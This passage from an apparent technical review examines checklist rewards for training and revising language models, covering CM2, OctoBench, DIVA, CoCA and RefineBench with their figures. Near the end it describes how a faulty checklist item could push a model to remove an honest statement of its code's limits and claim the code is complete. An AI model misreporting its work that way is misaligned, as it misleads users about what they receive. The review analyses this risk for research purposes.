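Zhang and colleagues compared the three ways of assigning rewards, using 500 held-out dialogues. Step-level training improved fastest at first, followed by turn-level training. Both later collapsed, while whole-run training kept improving. They conclude that the checklist items should be detailed but the reward should be assigned sparingly, because the judge's mistakes partly cancel out over a whole run. Misplaced credit, as in the train example, may also have contributed to the collapses. The comparison used checklist rewards rather than benchmark scores, so it doesn't show how much the agents' abilities differed.

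*Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Calling Agents with Iterative Reward Calibration* (2026) describes a related problem. If a necessary lookup earns a small reward but the run fails, the penalty for the failure can outweigh that reward, so training discourages the lookup. *TRCA* (2026) nonetheless scores each action separately, with items for useful information found, invalid actions and progress on the task.

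Training with groups of 48 runs per request led to higher rewards than training with groups of 24, probably because some runs end early and leave few examples of later turns. The final version of CM2 uses whole-run rewards and groups of 48.

### Training data and simulated tools

The dialogues come from Nvidia's synthetic collection of 310,000. Simple rules removed the badly formatted ones, leaving 280,000. GPT-5 then checked each of these up to six times, discarding it as soon as it found a fault, which left 30,000. Zhang and colleagues used 8,000 of the remaining dialogues to train an 8-billion-parameter base model by imitation, and another 8,000, chosen for their complexity, for reinforcement learning.

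The dialogues involve over 5,000 tools, and the team had no working versions of them. If the agent's call exactly matches one in the recorded dialogue, it gets the recorded result. Otherwise, a language model invents a plausible result based on examples from the dialogue. The same model, which has 30 billion parameters with 3 billion active at a time, is also the judge.

Simulation avoids a lot of engineering, but an invented result can conflict with the checklist. In one of the paper's examples, the recorded payment for a van exceeds the user's $500 target. The item requires the agent to suggest cheaper options instead of writing a caption. If a simulated tool returned $480, writing the caption might be the right thing to do, yet the agent would fail. GPT-5 can't easily prevent this, because its prompt bars questions that contain conditions such as "if". (The item also combines two requirements,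 although the prompt calls for atomic ones.)

### Results on three benchmarks

*Synthesize and Reward* (2026) describes τ²-Bench as a test of customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecom company, with a language model playing the user. It describes the multi-turn part of BFCL as a test of sequences of tool calls, including cases where a tool or a piece of information is missing. The third benchmark, ToolSandbox, also tests tool use in conversation.

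| Model | τ²-Bench | BFCL, multi-turn | BFCL, web search | ToolSandbox |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation, first 8,000 dialogues | 18.6 | 19.4 | 14.0 | 56.2 |
| More imitation, second 8,000 | 18.4 | 26.8 | 13.5 | 55.3 |
| CM2, second 8,000 | 26.8 | 36.5 | 27.5 | 68.2 |
| 8B reasoning model | 32.0 | 37.0 | 15.0 | 65.5 |
| 30B model (the judge) | 32.0 | 34.3 | 20.5 | 65.2 |

CM2 scored 8 to 14 points higher than training by imitation on the same dialogues. The τ²-Bench result is especially useful because it depends little on a judge. According to *When Should an Agent Refresh?* (2026), the benchmark's October 2025 release checks airline and retail tasks by comparing the final database with the correct one and looking for required information in the replies.

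The agent also scored higher than its own judge on every benchmark except τ²-Bench. On ToolSandbox, though, the judge did better in six of the seven scenario types. The agent's overall lead there comes from tasks with insufficient information, where it scored 70.3 and the judge scored 41.0. The agent had already scored 70.0 on those tasks before reinforcement learning, so checklist rewards didn't produce that advantage.

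Zhang and colleagues attribute the weaker τ²-Bench result to training runs of at most 10,000 tokens, when some of the benchmark's tasks need over 30,000. They also trained the 8B reasoning model on about 5,000 dialogues that use the benchmark's airline and retail tools. Its average score rose from 32.0 to 41.4 with CM2 and to 32.8 with imitation. CM2's largest gain over the original model was in telecom, from 22.4 to 37.0, even though the dialogues didn't cover telecom tools. This suggests that the agent learned something more general than how to use particular tools.

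The experiments compare reinforcement learning with imitation, but they don't compare checklists with another reward, so an agent trained on a single verdict about each run might have improved just as much. Kim, Chae and colleagues (2025) provide some indirect evidence in *Web-Shepherd* on whether checklists help models judge actions. They gave models five possible next actions on a website and measured how highly the models ranked the correct one. A score of 100 means the correct action always came first. On tasks from WebArena, a checklist raised GPT-4o-mini's score from 34.4 to 60.0 and GPT-4o's from 59.2 to 69.7, but lowered Qwen2.5-VL-72B's from 54.6 to 52.3.

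### OctoBench, single items against whole checklists

*OCTOBENCH* (Ding, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether coding agents follow instructions from users, system prompts, tool descriptions, and files that state a project's rules, such as how to name variables. The benchmark has 217 tasks and 7,098 checklist items, or about 33 per task. The agents work inside Claude Code, Kilo or Droid, programs that connect a model to a codebase and add their own instructions.

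Some of those added instructions are invisible to the user, and others apply only after a particular action. To find them, Ding and colleagues had a reference agent based on GPT-5.1 attempt each task 16 times and recorded everything it received. GPT-5.1 then wrote yes/no items from each run and merged the 16 lists, removing duplicates. People and a language model reviewed the merged checklists together, and people spot-checked 20% of them. In a separate audit, two annotators found that over 95% of the sampled items were clear, based on explicit evidence, and free of conflicts or duplication.

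Three judge models grade each agent's run, leaving out conditional items that never applied. The table shows the average pass rate and strict success for four of the eight models.

| Model | Single items passed | Whole checklists passed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 85.6% | 28.1% |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 83.9% | 18.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 80.9% | 14.7% |
| Doubao-Seed-1.8 | 79.8% | 9.7% |

The gap is large, but strict success is a harsh measure with 33 items. As on FollowBench, failures tend to occur together. If they were independent, Claude Opus 4.5 would complete fewer than 1% of its checklists. Even a perfect agent might fail some checklists, because an error rate just under 5% would put more than one faulty item in the average checklist, and the judges also make mistakes.

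Compliance also varied with the source of the instruction. In Kilo, Claude Opus 4.5 followed every applicable rule from project files in 91.7% of tasks, compared with 54.2% for tool descriptions and 37.1% for system prompts. Most models did worse in longer interactions. When Ding and colleagues added the failed items to the user's request, strict success rose by 7 to 17 points for the four models they tested, but they don't report how much a second attempt without this feedback would have helped.

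Such a checklist works only if the instructions are compatible. If the system prompt bans emoji and the user demands them, no response can satisfy both. Ding and colleagues kept such conflicts out of the main benchmark and put them in a separate set of 32 tasks, where the judge only records which instruction the agent followed. Agents usually followed the user and the system prompt over project files, but they differed on which of those two they put first.

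### When a valid route fails

A reference run shows what the tools can do and which instructions apply. Without one, a model writing a checklist has to guess. Kim and colleagues' checklist writer, which works from the instruction alone, sometimes included a step for filtering results on websites that had no filter. But a checklist based on a reference run can also require the method used in that run when other methods would work.

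Suppose the agent in the train example uses a fare-comparison tool instead of the train search and finds the same train. A strict judge would fail item 1 because it names the train search. Items 2 and 3 depend on item 1, so the agent would score 0 even though the calendar entry and the price are correct. If item 1 had the flag, the conversation would also end.

To prevent this, CM2's prompt instructs GPT-5 to allow different procedures that produce the same verifiable result. But one of the prompt's sample items checks whether the agent called a particular tool with a particular value. *EnvFactory* (2026) notes that agents can make independent lookups in a different order, or request a different number of results, without doing anything wrong. The risk is probably greater for the coding agents in *SWE-TRACE* (2026), because its rubrics can name the files and functions an agent should work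 on.

In *AgentLens*, Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues (2026) offer some evidence that this happens, although they didn't use checklists. They scored coding agents partly by how closely each run resembled other successful runs on the same task. Of 1,136 successful runs, 122 got low scores, and 15 of those were automatically classified as taking a valid but different approach. In a pilot test, the score separated successes from failures somewhat better when the reference was built from five runs instead of two.

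OctoBench's 16 runs don't provide the same protection, because each run can add items to the checklist and the agent has to pass all that apply, while each additional run in AgentLens adds an alternative path that an agent may follow. More runs make OctoBench's checklist less likely to miss a requirement, but they could also add items that nobody asked for, based on the reference agent's habits. The human review should catch some of these, and 79% of the items concern formats, styles and policies, which depend less on the path the agent takes.

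One remedy is to use broader items. Kim and colleagues replace separate steps for two filters with a single item about filtering, so their order doesn't matter, but this makes the exact mistake harder to find. *CIPO* (2026) instead tells the judge to treat the reference as one possible solution, which relies on the judge to recognise others.

*DRACO* (2026) takes a third approach, writing new items during training from the agent's own runs. As in candidate-based generation, the items reflect mistakes the agent makes, and no run has to serve as the correct one. But the prompt includes an instruction to look harder for faults when a run mostly succeeds, with an unnecessary detour as an example, so an unusual but valid route could still count as a mistake.

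## Choosing and revising answers with a checklist

A checklist can also improve a response without training the model. One method is to sample several responses to an instruction and keep the one with the best checklist score. Another is to tell the model which items its response failed and ask for a revision. Both use extra computation when the model answers, which researchers call test-time scaling.

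### Keeping the best of several responses

*BoN Appetit Team at LeWiDi-2025* (2025) describes the general form of the first method, best-of-N sampling. A model writes N responses in parallel, and a second model scores or ranks them to find the best. With a checklist, the score is the pass rate.

If a model fully follows an instruction 30% of the time, the chance that at least one of four independent responses succeeds is 1 − 0.7⁴, or 76%. The real gain is usually smaller, partly because a model tends to repeat its mistakes. *Test-Time Scaling for Open-Ended Reasoning at Small Model Scale* (2026) tests several ways of choosing between responses, including one that groups them by meaning and returns a representative of the largest group. On open-ended text, these methods did no better than taking a single response, because the responses didn't vary enough.

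None of those methods used a checklist. A checklist could select the one response that avoids a common mistake, even when a vote would discard it. But a grader can only select a good response if the model writes one. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) notes that extra computation has little effect when tasks are too easy or so hard that the model rarely reaches a correct solution.

The judge's mistakes also limit the gain. At the error rates that Dash and colleagues measured for GPT-OSS-20B, a response that breaks one of three requirements gets full marks about 22% of the time. Assuming independent errors, the chance that at least one such response gets full marks is 52% if the pool contains three of them and 97% if it contains fifteen. Sampling more responses therefore raises the chance of getting a good one, but also the chance that a bad one gets full marks.

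### Giving weight to the items that separate responses

*Check Your Work* (Cook et al., ACL, July 2026) addresses the related problem of how to combine the items into a score. Its method, DIVA (discriminative variance weighting), gives more weight to items that distinguish better responses from worse ones in the pool, to keep trivial or redundant items from diluting the reward.

If a share p of the responses pass an item, the variance of its answers is p(1 − p), which is highest when half pass and zero when all do. The table covers four responses to the Paris instruction and weights each item by its variance, the simplest scheme that fits DIVA's name.

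| Response | Exactly three bullet points | All about Paris | No "travel" | Pass rate | Weighted pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | yes | no | 0.67 | 0.57 |
| B | no | yes | yes | 0.67 | 0.43 |
| C | yes | yes | no | 0.67 | 0.57 |
| D | no | yes | no | 0.33 | 0.00 |
| Weight of the item | 0.25 | 0 | 0.19 | | |

All four responses are about Paris, so that item drops out. It had added the same third of a point to every response, so dropping it doesn't change the ranking. It wouldn't change standard GRPO training either, because GRPO standardises the rewards within each group. Only the weighting of the remaining items makes a difference. Here it breaks the tie between A, B and C, because two responses have the right number of bullet points and only one avoids "travel".

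This doesn't mean that the user cares more about the bullet count. An item that all four responses fail would also get a weight of zero, even if it were the user's main requirement. Variance alone also wouldn't remove redundant items, since two versions of the same question would have the same variance and both would count.

Cook and colleagues report an 11.8% improvement in Qwen3-8B's win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, ahead of reward models and earlier checklist methods. The improvement comes from training, not from choosing between finished responses. The figure could be in percentage points, which would raise a 50% win rate to 61.8%, or relative, which would raise it to only 55.9%.

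The result is still notable because AlpacaEval was a weak point for RLCF and does not inherently favor checklists. However, a gain in the length-controlled win rate would be stronger evidence than a gain in the ordinary win rate.

### Rewriting items that no longer separate responses

As a model improves in training, it passes more items every time, and they stop providing a signal. Items that it never passes don't provide one either. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Evolving Policy and Rubric via Capability Awareness for Open-Ended Generation*, rewrite both kinds of item. (They are a different team from those behind RubricBench and CM2.) Their method, CoCA, dates from October 2026 and works as follows:

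1. The policy writes four responses to a prompt, and four more with the checklist in view.
2. A judge, DeepSeek-V3.2, grades all eight responses on every item.
3. If all eight pass an item, a model rewrites it to be stricter. If all eight fail it, the model makes it more lenient. The item's weight stays the same.
4. The judge grades the responses again on the rewritten items, and GRPO uses the new scores.

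The rewritten items last for only one training step. When the prompt comes up again, the process starts from the original checklist.

CoCA also uses responses that the policy writes when given the checklist. If one of them meets requirements that the ordinary responses all missed, and has a higher overall score, the policy learns to predict words as it would if its prompt included that response and those requirements. Otherwise, GRPO also trains the policy on the checklist-guided responses.

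The table shows average scores on seven benchmarks in medicine, science and psychology.

| Model | Before training | Fixed checklists | CoCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 45.4 | 59.4 | 61.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 50.5 | 64.0 | 66.4 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 40.7 | 53.0 | 56.1 |

CoCA beat training with fixed checklists by 2.4 to 3.1 points, but it also used twice as many responses per prompt. With Qwen3-8B, its average lead on the three medical benchmarks fell from 3.0 to 1.4 points when the fixed-checklist run also used eight responses, so about half of that lead came from extra sampling.

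Only 14% to 16% of the rewritten items separated the ordinary responses as intended. But in 42% to 45% of the groups whose responses had all received the same reward, the rewards now differed, because one successful rewrite is enough to break a tie. If a group had four rewritten items, each with an independent 14% chance of success, at least one would succeed 45% of the time.

Rewriting alone, without the other parts of CoCA, raised Qwen3-8B's score on HealthBench's hard questions from 41.9 to 46.3, close to the full method's 46.9. On LLMEval-Med, another medical benchmark, rewriting alone lowered the score from 49.9 to 48.7, while the full method raised it to 52.8. Because of the extra grading and rewriting, a full CoCA run of 500 steps on the HealthBench training data took about 51 hours, compared with 25 for fixed checklists, although CoCA matched the fixed-checklist run's final score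 after 22.5 hours.

Training of this kind and best-of-N sampling each still help when the other is used. When Zhang and colleagues took the best of up to 16 responses, CoCA's lead over the model trained with fixed checklists stayed at about 4 points.

A rewritten item may no longer match what the user asked for. A language model audited 200 rewrites from each of three datasets and classified 94% to 98% as preserving the original intent. But in one of the paper's examples, an item about asking for a clinician's location becomes one about acknowledging regional differences, which a response can satisfy without asking for the location. The approach suits broad qualities such as completeness better than exact constraints. "Exactly three bullet points" has no stricter version, and tightening "about Paris" to "names a landmark in Paris" would add a requirement the user never set.

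### One round of revision

Revision can fix a fault that all the candidate responses share, while choosing between them can't. *LLM Self-Correction with DeCRIM* (2024) describes an early revision method. A model writes a response and splits the instruction into separate constraints, and a critic identifies the constraints that the response breaks. The model receives this feedback with the instruction and its previous response, and writes a new version. The critique and revision steps repeat until the response meets every constraint or the process reaches a maximum number of rounds.

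Suppose the model's first response to the Paris instruction is:

- The Louvre is home to the *Mona Lisa*.
- The Seine divides the city into two banks.
- The Métro is the cheapest way to travel around the city.

This passes every item except the one about avoiding "travel", so the feedback can be short: "The response should avoid the word 'travel', but the third bullet point uses it." The model changes that line to "The Métro is the cheapest way to get around the city" and keeps the others unchanged. The judge grades the new version, which passes all three items.

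After revising, the model has to check all three items again, because a revision can break something that was right. If the model had deleted the third bullet point, it would have removed the banned word but left the answer with the wrong number of bullets. A developer can guard against this by keeping the earlier version whenever the revision scores lower.

Feedback is more useful if it shows where the response fails as well as which checklist item it fails. The IF-CRITIC judge can provide this because its prompt requires explanations that refer to specific parts of the response. Wen and colleagues also prompt the judge to assess each constraint without considering whether the response follows the others.

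In *Check Your Work*, the model evaluates its own response against a checklist, then uses that evaluation to revise the response. Cook and colleagues report that this works better than free-form self-correction, in which the model repeatedly tries to improve its response without a checklist.

### Finding faults and repairing them

*RefineBench*, from November 2025, helps explain why a checklist might make such a difference. It tests revision on 1,000 problems in 11 domains, each with about ten checklist items on average. Maths accounts for 32% of the problems, humanities and social science for 19%, statistics for 16% and law for 14%. The sources include the California bar exam and essay questions from South Korean universities.

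For most problems, language models wrote the checklist from a reference answer, and the researchers corrected it. Six experts with doctorates judged 96.1% of 854 sampled items appropriate, though this check couldn't reveal requirements missing from the checklists.

Each of 34 models answered every problem and could then revise its answer up to four times. In "self-refinement", the model had to find any faults itself and could stop when it saw nothing left to improve. In "guided refinement", the next prompt included the checklist items the model had failed. GPT-4.1 graded every version. The table shows strict success as a percentage for six of the models.

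| Model | First answer | Final answer, self-refinement | Final answer, guided refinement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.5 | 31.3 | 94.7 |
| GPT-5 | 27.5 | 29.1 | 79.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 18.7 | 20.8 | 98.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 8.1 | 7.9 | 91.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 4.7 | 4.6 | 69.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.4 | 1.0 | 30.1 |

No model gained more than 2.6 points when revising without guidance, and many got slightly worse. When told which checklist items they had failed, most gained over 50 points, although the smallest models improved much less. DeepSeek-R1 was the only open model to exceed 90% with guidance, contrary to the paper's claim that most open models with at least 70 billion parameters did. Self-refinement without guidance worked somewhat better in law, where Claude Opus 4.1 gained 7.8 points and Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 5.0.

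Strict success also understates the damage from unguided revision. DeepSeek-R1's strict success barely changed, but its pass rate fell from 44.8% to 34.5%. Most of the loss came between its second and third answers, when 19.1% of the items went from passed to failed and only 8.1% went from failed to passed.

The gap between the two settings suggests that models can repair many faults that they can't find. Finding a fault requires both knowing what a good answer needs and noticing when an answer doesn't meet those requirements. To separate these two abilities, RefineBench also gave two models the full checklist without saying which items they had failed. The table shows strict success for their final answers.

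| Information for revision | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.3 | 4.6 |
| Full checklist | 75.8 | 48.2 |
| Failed items | 94.7 | 69.7 |

For both models, more than two-thirds of the benefit came from being shown the requirements, and the rest from being told which ones they had failed. Their main difficulty was therefore that they hadn't been told what the graders were looking for.

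In a further test, the developers gave models feedback from only half the checklist. The models dealt well with the faults they were told about but still struggled with the others.

The guided scores probably overstate how well models can repair their answers. The checklists come from reference answers, so an item can reveal part of the solution. If an item asks whether the response derives a particular value, a model that failed to find the value can insert it when revising. GPT-4.1 also identified the failed items and graded the revisions, so some revisions may score higher without being better. Grading the final answers with a different judge and a second set of items would help test this.

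For the same reason, the guided scores don't predict how well a model will do with a checklist it writes itself. In ordinary use, there is no reference answer, and a model that misses a requirement when it answers may also leave it out of its checklist. A self-written checklist should help most when the instruction states its requirements plainly, as with the banned word.

### The cost in extra calls

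The next table compares how many model calls each method needs for a six-item checklist. If the checklist doesn't already exist, each method needs one more call to write it.

| Method | Responses | Judge calls, one per item | Judge calls, whole checklist at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single response, no checking | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Best of four | 4 | 24 | 4 |
| One round of revision | 2 | 12 | 2 |
| Four rounds of revision | 5 | 30 | 5 |

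Revision can cost less than the table suggests because it can stop as soon as a response passes every item. But the user waits longer, since each round must follow the previous one, while a model can write four separate responses at the same time. Judging alone isn't expensive at this scale. In *RefineBench*, GPT-4.1's grading cost about 3 to 4 cents per problem when Gemini 2.5 Pro was revising its answers, and took 23 seconds with guidance and 51 without it.

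*Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* argues that a reported score depends on the whole procedure, including any judge calls. A fair test of revision would therefore compare it with best-of-N sampling that uses the same total compute, as well as with a single response.

### Revising toward a wrong item

A faulty item does more direct harm in revision than in selection, because selection can only choose a response the model would have written anyway, while revision asks the model to produce whatever the item describes. In RubricBench's SQL example, a generated item required the code to handle "all the cases". Feedback based on that item would push a model that had honestly explained the code's limits to remove the explanation and claim the code was complete.

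The judge can also make mistakes on a well-written item. Dash and colleagues found that GPT-OSS-20B correctly identified satisfied items 87.3% of the time. If a response meets all six items on a checklist and the judge's errors are independent, there is a 56% chance (1 − 0.873⁶) of at least one mistaken "no", which would trigger an unnecessary revision.

*Agent Planning Benchmark* (2026) describes an agent that had a correct plan for researching early predictions about AI and calculating their average timeframe. A critic suggested a more efficient version, and the agent adopted it, but the new plan was wrong because it left out a necessary data-processing step. In another case, a critic correctly pointed out that a single click wouldn't open a folder, and the revision fixed the plan.

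Keeping the highest-scoring version doesn't protect against a faulty checklist item, because the same checklist scores both versions. Judging each response as a whole could provide a second check, but it may overlook what the revision was meant to fix. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026), a judge preferred revisions based on user feedback to the original responses, but it preferred revisions made without the feedback even more.

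A developer could instead let the model reject an item that the instruction doesn't support, or show the failed items to the user before revising. The user can best say whether "all the cases" meant every one, though asking is less convenient than revising automatically.
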